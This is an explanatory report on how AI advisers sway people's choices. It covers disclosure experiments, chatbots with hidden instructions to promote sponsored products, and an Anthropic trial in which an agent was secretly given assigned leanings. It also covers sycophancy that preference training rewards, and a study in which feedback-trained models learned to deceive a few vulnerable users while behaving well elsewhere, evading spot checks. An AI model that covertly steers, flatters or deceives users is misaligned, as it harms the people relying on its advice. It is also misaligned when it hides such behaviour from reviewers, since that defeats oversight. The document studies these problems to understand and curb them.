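In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of disclosing only that advice came from an AI. They asked people to roll a die in private and paid them more for reporting higher numbers, so anyone could lie for money without being caught. Some people first read advice that encouraged honesty or dishonesty, written either by a person or by GPT-J, an early open language model. The main experiment had 1,817 participants.

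Honest reports would have averaged 3.5. People who read no advice averaged 3.98, so some were lying. Those who read AI-written advice to be dishonest averaged 4.61 if they knew an AI wrote it and 4.59 if they were told only that it was equally likely to come from a person or an AI, so disclosure made no difference. Advice to be honest didn't reduce lying, whether a person or the AI wrote it.

GPT-J is far weaker than today's models, but that hardly matters here because people couldn't tell its advice from a human's. A bigger limitation is that the advice was what many people wanted to hear. Someone looking for an excuse to claim an extra pound may not care who wrote the advice. The comparison group also knew there was a 50% chance that the author was an AI, so disclosure only removed that uncertainty.

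The researchers also hid the advice writers' financial incentive from every reader. The people whose dishonest advice was used to train GPT-J stood to earn £3 if a reader reported a six, and the rules forbade them to mention the payment. A reader could therefore know what kind of author had written the advice without knowing why it recommended lying.

Telling people that an adviser is an AI can matter a great deal when they would otherwise take it for a human, whereas people who open ChatGPT already know. Chatbots that phoned customers about loan renewals lost most of their sales when they disclosed that they were chatbots.

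### Telling people who pays

In the Bayreuth experiment, investors who used the bank's chatbot learned that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus that depended on which fund they chose, but not how large the bonus was or which fund triggered it. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% still chose the better one, compared with 34.4% when nobody had mentioned a financial interest. Given the margin of error, the disclosure could have raised that share by up to about nine percentage points, which would not be enough to undo the harm.

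The disclosure was accurate but hard to use. The bank's chatbot promoted the better fund about half the time, so investors who knew that the bank had an interest still couldn't tell whether the advice was bad. They had a reason to check the fees themselves, but they had wanted help with exactly that task.

Salvi and colleagues also tested a version with a warning at the start and a label on each sponsored book. The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower than without the warning and labels, but the difference could be due to chance. The true effect plausibly lies between a fall of about 12 points and a rise of 1. Even with a 12-point fall, nearly half of people would have chosen a sponsored book. The researchers ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, so the two groups may also have differed slightly for other reasons.

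When books were labelled as sponsored, some of the models occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of a book's quality or relevance. Otherwise, they persuaded people in much the same way with the labels as without them.

### Telling people about the instruction

The label showed which books were sponsored, but it didn't tell people that the chatbot added caveats to all the others. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label without connecting it to the advice. The end of the experiment supports this. The researchers explained its purpose, named the sponsored books, and let people decide again whether to keep their book or take the dollar.

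After the full explanation, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had been told to persuade, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Among people who used the search page, it fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance. People who had seen warnings and labels all along changed their minds as often as those in the groups that hadn't, so people seem to have learned something from the full explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

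It came too late to help them choose, though, and six out of seven stuck with their decision. They may have been happy with the book, found it awkward to admit that a chatbot had talked them into it, or thought a dollar wasn't worth the trouble.

A just-in-time warning would give the explanation when the advice appears. The "Sponsored" labels already appeared next to the books while people were choosing, so better timing alone probably wouldn't do much. The content would have to change too. A useful warning might disclose that the operator has told the assistant to promote the first book, then show how the same model describes all five books without that instruction. The user could then see which caveats had appeared only because somebody was paying. Neither the bookshop nor the Bayreuth experiment tried this. The operator would have to generate one extra answer from the model and would probably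 lose some commissions.

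## Can an AI sway people when nobody meant it to?

An AI adviser can still have biases from its training after a sponsor's instruction is deleted. Anthropic's trial with professional analysts gives the best estimate so far of how much such a bias can matter.

### Fifty analysts and a farming cooperative

Herdağdelen and colleagues recruited 50 people who work in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies whether one thing caused another. Each advised Greenfields, an invented farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. The board was deciding whether to offer the service to every farm or discontinue it. The board considered the service worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

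The data allowed more than one sensible analysis. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the choices the analysts faced. They could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost. They could compare farms with and without the service, adjusting for other differences, or compare the change in each group's productivity over time. They could study all members or only the enrolled farms, and they could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more. Finally, they had to recommend rolling the service out or ending it.

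A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision, and the agent then made the best honest case for that option. KIberblick reports that none of the analysts guessed that the agent's views were assigned.

On the four choices about method, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. That figure overstates the agent's influence, because analysts who ignored it would still have matched it about half the time. A better measure is how much an option's share changed with the agent's lean. On average, 86% of analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and 14% chose it when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points.

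| What the agent's lean affected | Effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The four choices about method | 72 points | below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a side already taken on method | 53 points | below 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the lean made no difference. For the final recommendation it was 0.069, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. This test was also less precise than the one for method, because each analyst made four choices about method but only one recommendation. By that stage, analysts had their own estimate and the board's threshold to compare it with, which left less room for the agent's opinion to influence them.

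But the agent had already influenced the estimate. In an unplanned analysis, the four leanings on method correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An analyst could reject the agent's opinion about the advisory service and still reach its conclusion, because the agent had helped choose what to measure and how.

### Whose idea was it?

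Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The 15% figure is weaker evidence than it seems that the analysts underestimated the agent's influence. When people are asked why they measured yield per hectare, they will naturally give a reason and may not mention where they first heard it. The ownership ratings are stronger evidence, although an analyst who adopted a good argument after thinking it over can reasonably consider it partly their own.

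Experts have overlooked outside influences on their judgement before. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers altered the asking prices on property listings. When valuing the properties, estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience relied on those prices as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted using the asking prices, while most of the estate agents credited the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. In Anthropic's trial, too, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the AI agent's influence.

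It is unclear how many of the analysts were persuaded and how many just went along. In 39% of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which suggests that accepting the agent's option was often convenient. But analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, compared with about 7% when it agreed. That looks more like persuasion, though some may have been tired of arguing. Giving the same people a similar problem a week later, without an agent, would help distinguish the two groups, because those who had been persuaded should make the same choices again.

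The trial has other limits. It used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming, so they may have had fewer opinions to defend than in their own field. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from choosing the most flattering analysis after seeing the data. The late registration is a bigger concern for the borderline results than for the 72-point gap.

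### Fewer mistakes with the agent

Working without the agent would have removed its bias, but it would probably have made the analyses slower and much more prone to error. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. All 50 analysts in the trial had an agent, and coin flips decided only what it favoured, so the trial provides no randomised evidence that the AI caused the improvement, though the gap is large.

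An AI agent can be less useful to people who don't know enough to check its work. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science who worked on a hiring test with the same AI tool. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the output, but completed less of the test.

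That kind of checking catches invalid work. But both options in the farming problem were valid, so an analyst could check every line of code and find nothing wrong with an analysis that the agent had steered.

### Why use a coin flip?

To study unintended persuasion, the researchers deliberately gave the agent a lean, because a natural one is very hard to study. If every analyst who works with Claude measures yield per hectare, Claude may have influenced them, or yield per hectare may just be the better measure. The researchers set the lean by coin flip, which has no connection with the merits of an option, so any difference between analysts whose agents leaned opposite ways must come from the agent.

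The researchers also checked what the agent did without an assigned lean. It chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Five choices with two options each give 32 possible combinations, so an agent choosing at random would produce any given one in about 3% of runs. The agent therefore had a strong lean of its own, even though nobody at Anthropic had instructed it to favour, say, one measure of productivity.

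The assigned lean is a less reliable stand-in for how an ordinary agent argues. The hidden instructions told the agent to promote one side, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. Without those instructions, it might have mentioned both options, or chosen one and started writing code without discussing the choice. Mentioning both would probably influence the analyst less than the agent in the trial did, but choosing without discussion could have more influence, because the analyst might not notice that there was a decision to make.

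### A hidden lean in everyday conversation

A chatbot's hidden slant had far less effect on political opinions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

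After eight weeks, the hidden lean had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

Most people don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often, so the hidden lean probably had few chances to influence them. Those people also already had an opinion, which the chatbot opposed. The analysts, by contrast, had to decide within the hour, many of them presumably had no view yet, and the agent was there to do the work. A lean is likely to matter more when someone asks which mortgage to choose than when it comes up in a chat about something else.

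### How training can reward steering

Models can pick up a habit of steering people because of what their training rewards. In a common form of post-training, the model writes several replies to the same message, and people choose the ones they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a preference model, which predicts how much people will like a reply. They then adjust the first model to write high-scoring replies more often. The scores reflect what pleased people at the time, which usually, but not always, helped them.

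This process can turn a small preference into a strong habit. Suppose someone asks whether they were right to shout at a colleague, and a model is equally likely to give a frank or a flattering reply. Users approve of 60% of the frank replies and 70% of the flattering ones. In the standard mathematical account of this training, the odds of flattery change as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^((0.70 − 0.60) / β)

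Here β controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.05, the odds of a flattering reply rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which takes flattery from 50% to 88% of replies. Most users liked the frank replies too, but the flattering ones scored slightly higher.

In two experiments with 1,604 people, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic replies higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. That gives a company a commercial reason to keep its model sycophantic, even if its staff dislike the behaviour.

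Companies can also reward engagement, such as long conversations or frequent visits. An early example is Xiaoice, a companion chatbot Microsoft released in China in 2014. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce* (2020), Zhou, Gao and colleagues measured its success by the average number of exchanges in a conversation, which they report reached 23. They recognised that completing a task quickly can shorten a conversation, but expected useful features to bring people back. This target doesn't prove that Xiaoice manipulated anyone, but a reply that ends a conversation, such as telling a tired user to go to bed, would score poorly even if the advice were good.

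A system can also raise its score by changing what people want. Someone who enjoys all sorts of films is harder to please than someone who watches only thrillers, so a film service may gain if its customers' tastes narrow. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues studied this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) with simulated users whose preferences changed with what they saw. Recommenders trained for long-term engagement had an incentive to move users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Penalising large shifts reduced the problem, and the recommenders could still keep users engaged. The simulated users' tastes changed according to the researchers' assumptions, so the experiment is better evidence of the incentive than of how far real tastes would move.

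Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found a similar problem in language models trained on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive when doing so earned approval, although nobody had instructed them to. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else, so a spot check of ordinary conversations would probably have missed the problem.

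User ratings are a weak safeguard because people often approve of an adviser that is steering them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues with 233 participants. Some of them consulted an adviser with secret instructions to promote a worse option, such as a fitness tracker that locked the buyer into a subscription. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% still called this adviser helpful, compared with 78.9% for a version given established influence tactics and 97.5% for a neutral adviser. Training on these ratings would have favoured the neutral adviser, but only by a small margin given how bad the other advice was.

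### What happens in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect what they really value, or their actions conflict with those values. Because a transcript seldom shows what someone values, the researchers looked mainly for conversations that could disempower someone, which they describe as having "disempowerment potential".

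Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest in three categories, from none to severe.

| Category | Example of a severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user trusts only Claude on moral questions | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
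| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort someone's beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one category, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Claude is also unusually sycophantic when people ask for guidance about relationships. It most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing with what they already believed, and much less often by making up false information.

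The users were rarely passive. They asked Claude who was right in a quarrel, or had it write a message to a former partner and sent it unchanged. Some later told Claude that the message "wasn't me". Claude gave them the verdict or script they had asked for without trying to persuade them, whereas a friend might have asked what they themselves thought.

Signs that someone had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret a message have no particular reason to tell the chatbot. The results cover only Claude and rely on a Claude model's ratings of the transcripts. When staff compared a set of these ratings with human ones, over 95% were within one level on the four-level scale. This gives some confidence in the general pattern, but a one-level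 error can mean that a moderate case is rated as severe.

### What users thought of it

The researchers also examined conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they still believed it.

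A company that trained a model directly on these ratings would risk rewarding the conversations it should worry about most. But the data don't prove that people preferred the harmful part. A user may have liked a warm reply that also confirmed a false suspicion, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated an equally warm reply that questioned it.

The researchers then tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies, had the same bias. They wrote 360 artificial prompts likely to produce disempowering replies, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and checked which answers the preference model scored highest. Choosing the highest-scoring answers barely changed the share that were disempowering. Anthropic's training therefore did not strongly reward such answers, at least on these prompts, but did little to discourage them.

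The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the models had changed, people had become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people had started leaving ratings.

About 2% of the conversations in the main sample showed moderate or severe vulnerability, such as acute distress or a major life crisis. In Williams and Carroll's simulation, 2% of users were vulnerable, and that was enough for the models to learn to single them out. A real chatbot seems to encounter vulnerable people about as often, though the two studies define vulnerability differently and there is no sign that Claude singled these people out.

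### One lean, millions of users

A human adviser's quirks affect only that adviser's clients. If one financial adviser slightly prefers renting and another slightly prefers buying, their preferences partly cancel out across a country. A popular model's advice leans the same way for everyone who asks.

Suppose ten million people ask a chatbot a question with two equally good answers, and the chatbot's lean toward the first raises the share who choose it from 50% to 55%. No individual user could detect the effect, but 500,000 more people would choose the first answer. If they had all decided independently, chance would typically have moved that number by only a couple of thousand either way.

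A lean this small raises the chance that two people make the same choice only from 50% to 50.5%. A lean as strong as the one in the farming trial has a much larger effect. If two analysts each follow the same lean 86% of the time, they agree on a given choice 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). They agree on all four choices about method 33% of the time, compared with 6% if each had flipped a coin.

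If one of these analysts reviewed the other's work, their agreement would look like independent confirmation. The trial's researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, including in AI safety research, according to IT之家.

Switching to another company's model may not avoid a model's bias. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to agree even when they are wrong. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a paper on AI in hiring, cites research that traces models' biases mainly to the text they first learn from, and evidence that training on human feedback makes their outputs considerably more alike. A job applicant rejected by one company's model may therefore face the same bias at the next company.

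Similar choices can do harm even when the adviser is good. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result that everyone can end up worse off by adopting the same algorithm, even if it beats every alternative each of them has. Its errors affect everyone at once, whereas different advisers would make different mistakes.

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* also simulates a freight market in which AI models choose carriers. On the first day, the models were nearly unanimous. After that, prices, capacity and ratings responded to their choices, and how long the consensus lasted depended on how the market worked. A popular carrier fills its lorries or raises its prices, which gives later customers a reason to look elsewhere. Statistical methods don't run out, so thousands of analysts can choose the same one without giving later analysts a similar reason to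 switch.

Language models may also be worse than people at choosing differently from one another when doing so is rewarded. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studied games in which players could earn more by making different choices from each other. People varied their choices, but the language models kept making similar ones.

Most of this research measures how similar the models are, and far less of it measures whether the people who consult them have become more alike. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* cites field evidence that access to generative AI made choices in the cryptocurrency market more uniform. These studies don't test for the same effect in everyday subjects such as health, careers and money, which would require comparing the decisions of people who asked the same chatbot with those of similar people who asked nobody.

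*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models how people's writing changes as they work with an AI. In this model, a shared assistant can draw everyone towards one style, while personalised assistants can let different styles survive. Advice might work the same way, but an assistant that adapts to each user could also start agreeing with each user.

### Asking for the user's view first

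The trial's researchers suggest that an agent could ask what the user thinks before giving its own opinion. In just over three quarters of the trial's decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. Asking first would give people a chance to form a view and make a later change of mind easier to notice.

The trial suggests that asking people for their own view first would help only somewhat. Among analysts who had already taken a side, the agent's lean still changed the final choice by 53 points, compared with 72 points overall. If people who have to state a view behave like those who volunteered one, asking first would remove about a quarter of the effect. The benefit could be smaller, because people who speak up without prompting are probably surer of themselves. Having a view does little to protect people if they don't argue for it, and Tomaino found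 that they argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI.

An agent that asks first also has something to agree with. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes a study that used two weeks of conversations from 38 people to compare five models with and without information about the user. The models often agreed with users more when given that information. Short profiles of the user caused the largest increases in three of the five models, although one model showed no significant change.

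An operator could avoid this by having the model write its recommendation before it receives the user's answer, then showing both together. The user would answer without the model's influence, and the model couldn't tailor its advice to that answer.

### Arguing both sides

The other proposal is for the agent to make the best case for each option. This addresses the cause more directly, because the agent in the trial influenced people by arguing for only one. An analyst who hears why a competent colleague might prefer yield per dollar has a reason to stop and think, even with no prior view.

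A two-sided answer can still favor one option through which one comes first, which gets the more vivid example and which gets the caveats. In the bookshop experiment, caveats about the other books were among the techniques most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored one. A busy user may also read both cases and then ask the model which it would pick.

Two-sided answers also suit only some questions. Someone with chest pain, for example, doesn't need to hear the case for ignoring it. The agent would have to judge which questions are really open, and its training could bias that judgement too.

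Whether this remedy works depends on why people follow the agent. If its arguments persuade them, hearing the other side should help. If they go along because it is convenient, they may skip the extra paragraph, and asking for their view first would at least make them pause. Neither proposal was part of the trial, but the same design could test both. Researchers could again choose the agent's lean by coin flip, then give some analysts an agent that asks first and others an agent that argues both sides. They could then measure how far the 72 points fall.

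Data analysts can also work out how their conclusions would change under alternative methods before signing an analysis, as Turner recommends. The four choices about method in the farming problem allow 16 combinations, and an agent that can write the code for one can probably run them all in a few minutes. If 15 of the 16 favoured rolling out the service, the agent's leaning would hardly matter. If they split evenly, the board would learn that its decision depends on whether it cares more about yield per hectare or yield per dollar, and it could make that choice itself.

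## When does advice become manipulation, and what do the rules forbid?

The agent in the farming trial argued honestly for sound methods, but the analysts didn't know that a coin flip had determined which methods it would favour. Whether the agent manipulated them depends on the definition of manipulation.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. The person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily discover it by thinking about their choice. The weakness may be one that nearly everyone has, such as relying too heavily on the first price they hear, or a personal one, such as debt or anxiety. Secrecy matters because people can correct for influences they know about. A customer who knows that a salesman earns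 commission can take his enthusiasm less seriously.

Gabriel and colleagues put more weight on whether the influence bypasses a person's reasoning. They treat secrecy as common in manipulation but not essential, citing counterexamples from the philosopher Michael Klenk. They judge harm to the person separately, along with autonomy and dignity. They also distinguish manipulation from exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. A trader who charges a fortune for water in the desert exploits a customer dying of thirst, even though the customer is better off for buying it.

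The two accounts differ most over intent. Susser and colleagues require it, so their definition of manipulation excludes a bias that training produced by accident. Gabriel and colleagues' definition, which doesn't require intent, is more useful for AI advisers because a flattering chatbot can do the same damage whether or not anyone meant it to flatter.

On either account, the farming agent is a borderline case. It hid why it took its side, but it gave the analysts real arguments that they were qualified to assess.

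### Four cases

The two accounts give four tests: whether the influence is hidden, whether it exploits a weakness, whether it bypasses reasoning, and whether it harms the user's interests. Four invented advisers show how the same adviser can meet some of these tests but not others.

- **The coach.** A user asks a fitness coach to nag them whenever they skip a run. One wet Tuesday it writes, "You told me not to let you off."
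- **The shopping assistant.** Asked for a good kettle, it suggests three that cost £40 or more. It leaves out an equally good one at £25 because the shop earns less on it.
- **The health adviser.** Someone asks whether to take statins, which lower cholesterol. The adviser accurately lists the benefits and leaves out the side effects, because its operator wants more people to take the drug.
- **The companion.** A lonely user talks to a chatbot every night. It says that it misses them and that a premium subscription would bring them closer.

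| Adviser | Hidden? | Exploits a weakness? | Bypasses reasoning? | Harms the user's interests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coach | No | Works on one, by request | Slightly | No, unless the user is unwell |
| Shopping assistant | Yes | The user's reliance on it | Yes, by omission | Yes, by at least £15 |
| Health adviser | Yes | The user's lack of knowledge | Partly, by omission | Possibly not |
| Companion | In part | Loneliness | Yes | Usually |

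The coach is the easiest to defend, since the user chose the pressure and can expect it. That defence would fail if the coach invented health statistics or played on the user's worries about their body. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of a pop-up telling people to keep working out so that they are "date ready". They also describe a coach that claims to optimise for health but optimises for engagement too. The claim is true but incomplete, and a user who doesn't know about the engagement goal can't understand why the coach nags them.

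Whether the shopping assistant manipulates the customer depends largely on what the customer expects. Nobody thinks a department store manipulates its customers by failing to mention the shop next door. But this customer asked for a good kettle and the assistant answered as an adviser, so the customer could reasonably assume that it had looked for one on their behalf. It wouldn't have misled anyone by saying, "Here are three of our more expensive kettles."

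The health adviser is a harder case, because every sentence it writes is true and gives a reason that the user can weigh. But the user can't weigh the risk of muscle pain, which the adviser leaves out. If statins are right for the user, the omission may even do them good. This looks like manipulation for a good end, which Susser and colleagues accept is possible. They consider it plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria to put healthy food at eye level, because the arrangement works without people noticing, but they think a greater benefit might justify it. They don't consider a nutrition label manipulative, because it helps people think.

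The companion is the hardest of the four advisers to defend. It mentions its subscription openly, but the user may not realise that its affection is part of the sales pitch. Gabriel and colleagues point out that people generally accept advertising in a market, where they expect it, but may not accept it from a friend or a therapist. The companion would also be exploiting the user's loneliness, even if the subscription were worth the money.

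### Persuading people for their own good

Defenders of the coach, and perhaps of the health adviser, can argue as follows:

1. People often fail to do what they themselves want to do, such as exercise.
2. An adviser can persuade them to do it, and they are then better off by their own standards.
3. They can still refuse, so the decision remains theirs.
4. Influence is acceptable if it makes people better off by their own standards and leaves them free to refuse.
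5. Persuading people for their own good is therefore acceptable.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The second is a strong assumption, because the operator would have to know what a user wants and whether the advice provides it. In the AI Security Institute's trial, discussing a personal problem with a chatbot left people no better off than chatting about hobbies. The third premise is sound when the adviser gives reasons, but weaker when the adviser relies on something the user hasn't noticed, because people can't refuse an influence they don't know about.

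The paternalism objection is aimed at the fourth premise. Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good. A person may reasonably prefer an idle Sunday to a slightly healthier heart, and an adviser that talks them out of it has decided for them how much health should matter. Gabriel and colleagues note that someone can gain materially from being influenced and still lose autonomy. A popular adviser would make this worse by applying one company's idea of a good life to millions of people.

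Becoming a parent or choosing a career can change what a person values, so nobody can fully judge such a choice beforehand by the standards they will hold afterwards. Gabriel and colleagues cite the philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi, who argues that even honest, rational persuasion about these choices may wrong someone by interfering with their right to discover through their own choice who they will become. On this view, an adviser could describe what parenthood involves but should hesitate to recommend it.

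The usual reply to the charge of paternalism is that the user agreed beforehand to be persuaded. An AI exercise coach, for example, isn't imposing its own view of exercise if the user set the goal and asked for reminders. This is a good reply, but it covers only what the user agreed to. Someone who asks for reminders hasn't agreed to be shown invented statistics, and accepting forty pages of terms and conditions barely counts as agreement.

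A user who asks a coach on Sunday to nag them may want to stay in bed on Tuesday. Sunday's request shouldn't always take priority, because the user may have learned something since, such as that their knee hurts. A coach would respect both wishes reasonably well if it let the user cancel the arrangement at any time and eased off for pain or illness as the physiotherapy agent did.

Prior consent doesn't justify the health adviser's persuasion, because the user wanted to know whether to take statins and never asked for help in sticking to a decision. After hearing both sides, the same person might well choose the drug and ask for daily reminders, and it would then be acceptable for the adviser to nag.

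People also seem to want less steering from AI than from human advisers. *Autonomy or Guidance*, a study of health and financial advice by Yasmin Wiesenfeld and Oded Nov, found that people preferred a human expert to give them a set of options plus a recommendation, but preferred an AI to give only the options. The blog post *People want recommendations from human experts, but "just the facts" from AI* summarises the study.

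This is a modest reason for an AI adviser to offer options first and recommend one only on request, but the study recorded only what people said they wanted in hypothetical situations. Wiesenfeld and Nov also note that many people keep using AI systems that make decisions for them. An adviser that offers options can still influence the choice by selecting which ones to show, and the shopping assistant's three kettles were such a selection.

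### What the EU AI Act bans

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the ban applies only if a practice meets all of the article's conditions.

| Condition | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Supply or use | Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it |
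| Technique | It works below the level of consciousness, or is purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Distortion | Its objective or effect is to change behaviour materially |
| Impaired decision | It appreciably reduces people's ability to make an informed decision, and they decide differently as a result |
| Significant harm | It causes such harm to someone or is reasonably likely to |

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. The ban's wording partly supports this reading, since Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes it as covering techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour. A model that learned in training to keep people talking by making them feel guilty could therefore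 fall under the ban, even if its developers never planned that. On this point the law is closer to Gabriel and colleagues than to Susser and colleagues.

According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part I*, significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Its examples of banned techniques include hidden images, sounds too faint to notice consciously, and a chatbot that impersonates someone. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

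The article does not prohibit the coach, because nagging openly at the user's request is neither subliminal nor deceptive. The shopping assistant may well meet every condition except significant harm, since a £15 loss is not significant for anyone who can afford a £40 kettle. The article mentions groups, so a regulator could argue that the losses of a million customers add up to significant harm to a group, but a court would probably have to accept that reading.

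The health adviser's omission might count as deceptive and could change a patient's decision. Whether it was illegal would then depend on medical facts. Failing to mention that a drug can cause mild muscle pain is unlikely to significantly harm someone who needs the drug, but hiding a dangerous interaction with another medicine could.

The companion comes closest to breaking the law. Losing a few pounds a month probably wouldn't count as the kind of harm the article describes, but emptying one's savings or withdrawing from everyone else one knew would. The companion might also fall under Article 5(1)(b), which bans AI systems from exploiting certain vulnerabilities in harmful ways. Gabriel and colleagues quote a 2023 draft that would have protected people with particular "known or predicted personality traits". The final text covers only age, disability and a person's social or economic situation,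 so a lawyer would have to argue that loneliness is part of someone's social situation.

Both bans can apply to agents as well as chatbots. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* reports that the AI Act's official help desk considers the bans potentially relevant to how companies design agents.

Article 5 therefore bans only serious abuse. It does not cover most of the steering that researchers have measured, such as recommending a sponsored novel or a slightly worse suitcase, because each person loses so little.

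### European consumer law

Consumer law is better suited to small losses. The EU's 2005 rules on unfair commercial practices already prohibit misleading claims and omissions. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace them with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal. It would apply 12 months after entering into force.

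Article 10 of the proposal would forbid traders to design or run online interfaces in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The ban would apply even without significant harm, so it could cover the shopping assistant in the kettle example. A similar rule currently applies only to online platforms, but this one would cover every trader with an online interface. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some widespread infringements. The proposal also lists 62 practices that would always be illegal. Ten are manipulative designs, such as creating a false impression of scarcity, according to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*.

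It is unclear how a rule about interfaces applies to a conversation. A fake countdown clock looks the same to every visitor, so an inspector can record it with a screenshot, but a chatbot may add caveats about one kettle for a single customer and never use the same wording again.

The proposal would also protect a wider group of vulnerable people. Besides age and disability, it covers any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement, which could include a recent bereavement. That would make a case against the companion easier than under the AI Act.

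Articles 26 and 27 deal with software that makes contracts for consumers. According to Dolejš, users would have to choose, when first using such an agent, whether it asks for approval of every contract, asks only for some kinds, such as those above a chosen price, or makes contracts on its own. They could change this setting at any time. An agent that asks for approval would have to state the price and the seller first. Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück whose work the Commission drew on, calls these articles the most innovative part of the proposal. They also include a duty to inform consumers, meant to stop agents from becoming "double agents" that secretly serve someone else.

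These settings would help with Amazon's idea of ordering a household's groceries ahead of time, because the family would have to opt in. They would do less about which products the agent selects, since a parent who approves every purchase still sees only the cereals it proposes.

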